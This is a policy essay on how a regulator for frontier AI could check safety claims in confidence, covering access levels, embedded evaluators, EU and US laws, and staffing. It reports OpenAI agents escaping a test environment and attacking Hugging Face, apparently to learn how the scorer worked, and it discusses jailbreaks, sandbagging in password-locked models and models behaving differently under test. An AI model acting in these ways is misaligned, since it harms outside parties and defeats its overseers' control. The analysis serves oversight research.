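# Designing a regulator for advanced AI safety: staff, confidential disclosure and cross-border sharing

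## Why some AI safety claims must be checked in confidence

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws identify them by computing power, revenue or spending. These companies make safety claims, which are statements that a model lacks a dangerous capability or that its safeguards work. A regulator for advanced AI safety is a public body that checks these claims and can act when they are wrong. Much of the evidence it needs should not be published, so its design depends heavily on how its officials obtain, assess and protect confidential information.

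A developer may claim that a model's safeguards stop it from helping a novice make a biological weapon, and a lot can depend on whether that is true. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the document reporting the model's tests, Anthropic judged that the model had capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons but fell short of the company's threshold for novel ones. It called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models, and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, as giving limited "uplift" (help beyond what a person could manage with ordinary tools) to people who otherwise lack the ability to build such weapons.

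### The evidence behind one claim

Some of the evidence consists of test questions. Questions in the Virology Capabilities Test describe an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker must say what went wrong or what to do next. They cover laboratory knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses and is hard to find by web search, according to *Biological weapons development*, a TakeoverBench page that tracks scores. The large developers already share the test among themselves through an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum.

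Questions measure knowledge, and a novice needs more than that, so Anthropic has also run trials with people. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps. Groups this small can reveal a large effect but could easily miss a moderate one, and a written plan does not show that someone could build the weapon. Even so, the institute found no such trial at any of the six other developers it reviewed in July 2025. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports similar trials, along with attacks by expert testers and attempts to evade the screening of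 DNA orders. Based on those results, the company could not rule out a worrying level of uplift, and it released the model under stricter safeguards.

That makes the claim depend more on the safeguards, and the best evidence about safeguards is a record of their failures. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. OpenAI has published refusal rates from its jailbreak evaluations for cyberattacks, in which GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A checker would most want to know which requests made up the other 8.5%, what prompts got them through, and how useful the answers were. A refusal rate doesn't include these details, which a checker would also want for a biological safeguard.

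A checker also needs to know how the safeguards work. OpenAI's safeguards include activation classifiers, which read a model's internal state for signs of abuse. An outsider who knows their design can target their weak points. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a repost of OpenAI's account, says that non-public tools and design details made the British government's testing more thorough than public materials would have allowed. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the partnership well, but the claim is plausible.

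Claims about safeguards also depend on security, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without the developer's filters. OpenAI mentions stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of Astra, but judging whether these would stop a capable thief takes far more detail. The file should also include reports of near misses. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises voluntary guidance from October 2026. In that guidance, US agencies defined a near miss for AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) as an event that stopped short of an incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

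### Why publication is a poor answer, and trust a worse one

A rubric that lists the key steps towards a weapon would help someone trying to build one. A prompt that defeats a safeguard keeps working until the developer fixes the fault, and may still work on a competitor's model afterwards. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later models may learn the answers in training.

The commercial argument for secrecy is harder to assess, because companies gain from calling things secret. Part of it is surely right, since a rival could copy the design of a good classifier without paying for the research. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the company's record of progress in perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) as competitively sensitive and publishes it anyway. A company can therefore call information "sensitive" when revealing it would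 do some commercial harm but is still possible, and an official needs to be able to distinguish such information from what can't be revealed at all.

A company that expects to be sued also has reason to write less down and to tell officials less. Suppose an engineer writes in June that a certain kind of prompt gets past the biological filter, and an attack follows in August. If the victims sue, the memo is evidence that the company knew, and they may obtain it through civil discovery, the stage at which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence. This risk is no longer remote for AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit connected with Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026 after escaping a test environment.

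One compromise is to publish a report with the dangerous parts redacted, as Anthropic did with its risk report of August 2026. This protects the secrets, but readers may be unable to examine the evidence for a conclusion and so have to take it largely on trust.

A developer's safety claims deserve some trust. An admission that reflects badly on its own product, such as Anthropic's remark about Mythos 5 without safeguards, is more credible than an assurance that the product is safe. But the company making a claim usually also chooses the tests, hires the graders, sets the threshold and earns money from the release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Rival developers face the same difficulty. OpenAI complains that it makes consequential safety decisions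 without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

Honest developers can also be wrong about what their systems have done. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for the EU's AI rules, had received incident reports from the companies but still lacked complete information. She said that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing and that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press.

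When safety claims are checked in confidence, the public must trust the checker. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, objected in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that decisions of such public consequence need a public explanation. His objection is stronger against secret conclusions than against secret evidence. An official can announce that a biological safeguard failed, and what the developer must do about it, without publishing the prompt that defeated the safeguard.

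### Who does the checking

Several kinds of organisation could examine the biological claim. A standards body sets out how to do the work properly, including how many people an uplift trial needs. An evaluator tests the model by running that trial or attacking the safeguards. An auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's records and internal controls meet the requirements of a law or the company's own published policy. A regulator has the legal power to demand documents from the company and impose consequences. One organisation may fill more than one of these roles, and a government body can test models for years without being a regulator.

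Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as a form of regulation in which officials have standing access to a company's non-public information and discretion to act on what they learn. The model comes from banking, where supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview staff at all levels, look at new products before launch and ask for changes when a pattern worries them. For AI, Wills proposes that the legislature forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials would start with regular reports and informal guidance. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

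Checking safety claims in confidence lets officials learn before they write rigid rules. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, also argue for starting now to build the capacity to collect and share sensitive information, because institutions take years to build and evidence of danger may arrive late. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible. Wills is more cautious. He warns that supervision can spread beyond the most serious risks, that discretion can turn arbitrary, that poorly paid officials may defer to the industry, and that a regulator full of company secrets is a target for hackers. He thinks careful design can contain these problems, so the regulator's success would depend heavily on its design.

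Other industries have had decades to work on it. The seven bodies below all see material that the public does not.

| Body | What it oversees | Secrets it sees | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank supervisors (chiefly the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) | Banks and their holding companies | Loan files, risk models, confidential ratings | Mostly bank fees and insurance premiums; the Federal Reserve uses its own income |
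| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Auditors of listed companies and brokers | Audit working papers | Listed companies and brokers, through a levy |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Civilian reactors and nuclear materials | Plant security plans, reactor designs | Mostly licensees, through fees |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Aircraft makers, airlines, air traffic | Design data, voluntary safety reports | Taxpayers and air travellers, through general and aviation taxes |
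| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medicines, medical devices, most food | Unpublished trial data, manufacturing methods | Taxpayers and industry, through user fees |
| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | US securities brokers | Trading and customer records | Member firms, mainly through fees |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States' use of nuclear material | Material inventories, facility designs | Member states |

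The comparisons are loose. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. The IAEA inspects states under agreements they have signed, and the PCAOB inspects auditors rather than the companies whose accounts they check. A larger difference is that bank examiners and accountants work with measures their professions settled long ago, and AI has few of these. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that tests which look only at an AI agent's final answer can miss a serious mistake the agent made while reaching it.

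### Who oversees frontier developers in December 2026

| Authority | What it does | Binding power? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests models and safeguards by agreement | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models by agreement; writes voluntary guidance | No |
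| California | Requires published safety frameworks and incident reports (SB 53) | Yes |
| New York | Sets similar duties with faster incident reports (RAISE Act) | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Would add annual independent audits (SB 315) | Yes, once the act is in force |

On paper, the European Commission's AI Office is the strongest of these. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In early November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests.

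Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests. The Act's reach is also unsettled, because it exempts some research activity and these agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

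Neither the British institute nor CAISI has statutory power to compel a developer to do anything. CAISI is a unit of the US Commerce Department, and the Trump administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out the unit's responsibilities.

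In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Mondaq (2026) notes that the order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing and covers only models that pass classified thresholds for cyber capability. On that description, it would not cover a model dangerous only in biology. The administration finished the testing framework in August but, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported, did not release it. Officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The conclusions are now as hard for the public to see as the evidence, and Toh's objection applies most strongly to this arrangement.

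The White House also has a voluntary accord with six technology companies. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

In the United States, the binding duties on AI developers come from the states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares them. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law and an Illinois bill both set a 72-hour deadline and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Illinois bill, which was awaiting the governor's signature in mid-2026, would also make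 Illinois the first state to require annual third-party audits.

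## What access a regulator needs to test a claim

The American state laws mostly require developers to describe their safeguards and report incidents, but a regulator needs much more than that to test a safeguard. The claim discussed earlier, that a model's safeguards stop it from helping a novice make a biological weapon, has to pass through six steps: the developer states it, supplies evidence and grants access, and then the regulator repeats or varies the tests, issues a finding, and orders or requests a correction. A gap in access at one step usually carries over into the next.

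### Stating the claim and supplying evidence

The claim is too vague to test as it stands. An official would need to know which version of the model it covers, which safeguards were running, who counts as a novice and how much help is too much. The official would also need a baseline. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, counts help with a biological weapon towards a catastrophic risk only if the help is not publicly available. Under a definition like that, the baseline has to be a comparison group with ordinary internet access, like the one in Anthropic's uplift trial.

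Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around specific claims that an outsider can verify or falsify. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is about to try this at OpenAI. One of the four claims it will examine there is that models used internally have not attempted "subversion", meaning covert work against their developer's controls. A falsifiable biological claim might state that twenty specialists, given a week each, failed to get a usable laboratory protocol from the released model. But if the developer alone chooses the wording, it can pick a claim it is sure to meet, for instance one that covers only the released model and not the copies its own staff use.

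The developer hands over its test results, grading rubrics and records of jailbreaks. An official who only reads this file can't see what the developer left out. For example, the file might include three reassuring uplift trials but omit a fourth that the team stopped halfway, which would make the other three less reassuring. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds this weakness in the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Under that proposal, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to redact, while an annual auditor would check only whether the company had followed the framework. Khan proposes filing an unredacted version with a regulator in confidence. That would let the regulator see the redacted material, but not tests that were never in the report. To find those, the regulator needs access to the underlying records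 or to people who remember the tests.

### What each level of access can establish

Developers can open up to an assessor at several levels, and each answers a different question about the biological claim.

| Access to | What an assessor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the reported tests support the claim | Whether the file is complete |
| Staff | How the team chose its tests and threshold, and which results worried people | Whether staff speak freely |
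| The deployed model | Whether particular attacks get past the safeguards | Whether a refusal means that the model lacks the knowledge |
| A version without safeguards | How much a thief or a successful jailbreaker could learn | Whether the model performs below its ability in tests |
| Model internals | Whether stronger attacks work, and sometimes whether the model recognises a test | What many of the internal signals mean |
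| Models used only inside the company | What risks exist before any release | How the released version will behave |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, compares the main levels of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers. White-box access, to the weights and the activity inside the model, allows stronger attacks, closer study of how the model reaches an answer, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. The paper also covers access to code, training data, documentation and internal test results, which helps an auditor choose better tests. For biological safeguards, the ability to run stronger attacks probably matters most. A tester who sends 500 prompts and gets 500 refusals knows only that those prompts fail. If the tester could also read the filter's internal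 signals, they could search for the inputs it misses, as could someone who had stolen the weights.

A refusal can also hide what a model knows, and removing the safeguards does not always reveal it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples often recovered it fully, but they warned that the method may be unreliable where nobody can supply such examples. This is a limit in biology, because the regulator would need virologists able to write the example answers, and would then have to keep those dangerous answers secure.

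This access helps little if the assessor gets it late. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough. A model may do serious harm inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. These reasons are sound, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it carries out such evaluations.

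OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these included the feasibility of planning laboratory work. Access to early versions helps mainly with the first of Apollo's problems. An official checking procedures would want to know who reads the conversations that the biological filter flags, how quickly they act, and whether the filter covers employees' accounts as well as customers'.

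The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that company records can reveal facts that nobody could learn by testing the released model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR was more tentative about motive, concluding that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

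Transcripts record what agents wrote and did, but they can't confirm on their own what in the training led to it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's proposed method for investigating incidents, which also calls for staff interviews and a study of the training conditions. A report on one break-in also couldn't establish how common such failures were. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

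### Testing, finding and correcting

Repeating a test catches different faults from varying it. A regulator that reran Anthropic's uplift trial with the same rubric and model might discover a scoring error. With 50 people in each group, it could also detect a smaller effect. Only new questions and new kinds of attack can show whether the developer had tuned its safeguards to the familiar ones. The regulator needs a version of the model without safeguards, enough computing time and a secure place for participants to work to run these tests. If it has to borrow the developer's prompts and graders, it may repeat the developer's mistakes.

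Partial access matters less when the claim is false, because a single prompt that reliably produces a weapons protocol refutes it, even if the tester saw little else. To support the claim, the tester must have looked where failures were likely, and partial access may have prevented some of those checks. An official who had only the public model for two weeks can report that no attack worked in that time, but shouldn't conclude that the safeguards hold.

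A regulator needs a second round of access to check that a developer has fixed a problem. The developer may block only the exact prompt that the regulator found and leave the underlying weakness in place, so the regulator has to test again with variations. The regulator also needs some power to make the developer act. OpenAI's June proposal would require a federal evaluation before release, but Khan points out that the evaluator could not block the release and that the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. An understaffed evaluator would then have very little influence. Anthropic's rival proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails.

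### Standing access and the case for supervision

All six steps depend on the official knowing which claims to question. In Wills's scheme, supervisors learn this through standing access, which they can use without a formal investigation. That access includes observing internal meetings.

Officials need both access to information and discretion to act on it. Without discretion, they have to wait until a company breaks a rule, and rules written for this year's models may be irrelevant to next year's. If they have discretion but little information, they are guessing about when and how to act. Wills adds that discretion can encourage openness, since a company that shares information and responds to concerns may expect lighter treatment.

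Anthropic, like Wills, draws a comparison with banking. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect.

In an essay on continuous supervision, Bennett thinks wide rights to information, monitoring that continues between inspections, and officials who get to know one company well matter more than stationing officials in the company's offices. Bennett finds that familiar picture of supervision somewhat misleading. An official who knows the company well might hear about a jailbreak months before an annual auditor finds it in a file. Wills expects supervisors to learn of new capabilities before the public does, and to see how developers use AI in their own work.

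Wills also warns that flexible oversight can leave companies unsure how to comply and that overzealous supervisors could obstruct useful innovation. Close access makes officials more likely to defer to the industry, because those who spend years inside one company may come to share its views.

In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The third is the least certain, because officials can use what they see only if they can tell a dangerous result from a harmless one. That may be getting more difficult. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory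 audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

### What current laws and proposals allow

| Instrument | Who gets access | What they can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | European Commission | Documentation and other information | Does not reach the model |
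| EU AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office, or experts appointed for it | The model, including source code | Applies only on two grounds |
| Executive Order 14409 | US government | Certain models, for up to 30 days | Voluntary, and for cyber capability only |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 | An auditor hired by the developer | Records, staff and systems | Covers compliance with the developer's own framework |
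| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | A licensed verification organization | The same, for continuing assessment | Covers only the largest developers |

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documentation a provider must already keep, plus any further information it needs to judge compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The risk of a fine gives a company some reason to disclose the fourth uplift trial. The formal requests of 24 August belong to this first stage.

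Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the documents prove insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It can request access through an application programming interface (which lets software send queries to the model) or other technical means, including source code. On a generous reading, that covers the weights and a version without safeguards. Neither article mentions interviews with staff. In a biological case, the office could ask for the trial data first and the model later, and a provider that refused would risk a fine.

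American officials get less access. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can voluntarily give them 30 days with a model before releasing it to "trusted partners", selected companies that receive it early, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The federation objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. It proposes federally funded research centres, which do not rely on developers' money, as independent assessors. Even if the order covered biology, 30 days might be enough to run a short uplift trial, but hardly enough to also recruit the participants, study the results and test a correction.

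The FRONTIER Act would give outsiders much deeper access, if Congress passed it. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One cosponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill in November and may advance it without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The clauses below come from the July text.

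That text requires an annual audit of each developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor gets timely access to whatever records, staff and systems the audit reasonably requires. But the auditor's job is to check whether the company follows its own safety framework, so it might have trouble arguing that it needs a version of the model without safeguards. The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read everything on its premises, and the bill does not require these restrictions to be reasonable. They are sensible precautions for a list of working jailbreaks, but they make it harder for the auditor to show later what it read.

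Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer controls its risks adequately. The IVO reports at least every six months, and its work includes models that the developer uses only internally. The bill lets the developer impose only security conditions that are reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. A developer that refuses access faces a penalty of up to $1 million per day.

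An auditor's conditions can protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, while an IVO's can protect only trade secrets and confidential business information. This is an odd gap in the drafting, because a prompt that defeats a biological filter is more of a public danger than a business secret.

The official in charge, an Under Secretary of Commerce, would get much of this information second-hand, because the IVO examines the systems and talks to the staff. Section 5 lets the Under Secretary read the IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials, and order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding. For the annual audits, the bill is unclear about which version of the report the Under Secretary receives. One clause provides a redacted copy on request, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send an unredacted copy. Large developers must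 also submit a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

After an IVO recommends a correction, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO has another 7 to judge whether the response is adequate. Section 5 penalises a developer for failing to describe its response but not for rejecting the correction, and the bill leaves later rules to define when corrective action becomes mandatory. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A serious weakness in a biological filter might not count as an imminent catastrophic risk if there is no known attacker.

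### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

The deepest access outsiders have obtained in the United States comes from company promises. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside a developer. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said the evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence".

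Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that published findings, or evaluators who also worked for a rival, would reveal trade secrets. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Staff would probably be less candid with a colleague in the room, and METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

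Anthropic announced its first evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, on 18 September. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A more substantial arrangement followed in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

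Evaluators do not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it will generally try to share it after internal approval when the need is strong enough. The architecture may not matter much for testing a biological claim. The exclusion of privileged material could matter more, since a company might ask its lawyers to investigate a serious safeguard failure.

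OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Apollo will send six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A team from Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks on site. Its task, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is to find out how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

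Apollo will see training data, unreleased models and monitoring records, but only for agreed claims, specific models and set periods. It may suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI decides which of them it can meet, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

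Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He has a point about staff access, because under the same terms an assessor looking for an abandoned uplift trial might never meet the person who ran it.

Biology has had a smaller share of this new access. OpenAI's four assignments concern alignment (whether models act as their developers intend), monitoring and model internals. At Anthropic, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. NDTV reports that SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval,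 subject to redactions. METR is in the third tier. Anthropic has said it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

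## Hiring, paying and funding expert staff

Even with full access to a model, a regulator can test its biological safeguards only if staff know how to attack them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. It refused their direct requests, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe. Work like this takes engineers who can write the algorithm and a biologist who can judge whether the recipe would work.

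### Which skills are scarce

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call people who can run scientifically valid tests of frontier models the scarcest resource for a new oversight body, and warn that their expertise is increasingly found inside private companies. Evaluators gain much of this expertise through practice. According to the think tank IFP, they have to try different set-ups to get a model's best performance, then read through hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem or brute-forced an answer. Company staff get the most practice because they work with each new model first.

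Security specialists are easier to find outside the AI companies because banks, consultancies and intelligence agencies employ them, but a regulator would have to compete with those employers. Most virologists and chemists have never worked for an AI company, and many work in universities and government laboratories. IFP expects CAISI, the US testing unit, to develop its chemical and biological tests with agencies such as the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy. Biologists who also understand how AI models fail are much rarer, but pairing a biologist with an engineer mostly solves that problem.

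Investigators and lawyers are probably the easiest to recruit. Financial regulators and competition authorities already train people to interview reluctant witnesses and establish who knew what and when. These recruits would need technical help to interpret the agents' messages in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. But a regulator doesn't have to outbid frontier developers for every post, which reduces the pay problem.

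### Staff, budgets and vacancies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the largest public bodies that test AI models. In June 2026, it reported on its website that it had £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy, strategy and operations teams. It also has priority access to the country's public supercomputers. In October the government promised an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

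The EU AI Office has binding powers that AISI lacks, but its headcount is harder to interpret because it includes people who promote AI or coordinate policy as well as those who assess models. The European Commission put the total at more than 125 in 2025. The office has hired technology specialists as contract agents, who are fixed-term staff on the Commission's pay scales.

CAISI is much smaller. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million, because CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund spread over two years. IFP estimates that an employee on a salary of $195,200 costs about $350,000, including benefits, premises and other running costs. At that rate, $15 million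 would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing power.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, took over as acting director. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader and had lost other staff. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. In a unit of perhaps 40 people, those three could be most of the senior management.

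### How large is the pay gap?

The AI Security Institute's August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, gives the clearest public figures on pay. Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, and each salary consists of a base and a "technical allowance". At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, almost half the salary. The institute also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base alone, which adds about £21,600 at that level.

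The New York Times converts £145,000 to about $195,000, almost the same as the $195,200 in IFP's estimate. IFP's figure is the highest step of the top grade on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. Some federal posts pay more, but the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the maximum at around $250,000 and calls that a fraction of what companies offer even to median AI talent.

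The size of that fraction depends on the benchmark for industry pay. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) uses roughly $1 million a year for a high-quality AI engineer, without giving a source. The New York Times reports that many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, which suggests that $1 million is too low for the most sought-after people. But these packages usually include shares, whose value depends on how the company does. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. An early employee may have become rich without a salary of millions, and someone joining today can't count on the same growth.

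Thomas's figure therefore seems reasonable for an experienced engineer whom several developers want to hire, but it would be far too high for most of the biologists, investigators and lawyers.

British and American salaries are nearly identical, so pay is probably not the whole explanation for AISI's advantage. Technology companies generally pay less in London than in San Francisco, which makes £145,000 more competitive there. But AISI can also offer a secure budget, stable work and opportunities to publish, which CAISI has struggled to provide. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of attackers, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. A salary near $200,000 can evidently attract good people if the rest of the job appeals to them, although this evidence leaves out the candidates who turned AISI down.

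### Ways to narrow the gap

AISI's technical allowance is one way to pay specialists more without raising every civil servant's salary. In its job advert, AISI places the role outside the standard pay framework for government digital staff because the work requires deep expertise in frontier AI. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, which is good evidence that the arrangement helps with recruitment but doesn't show that they stay.

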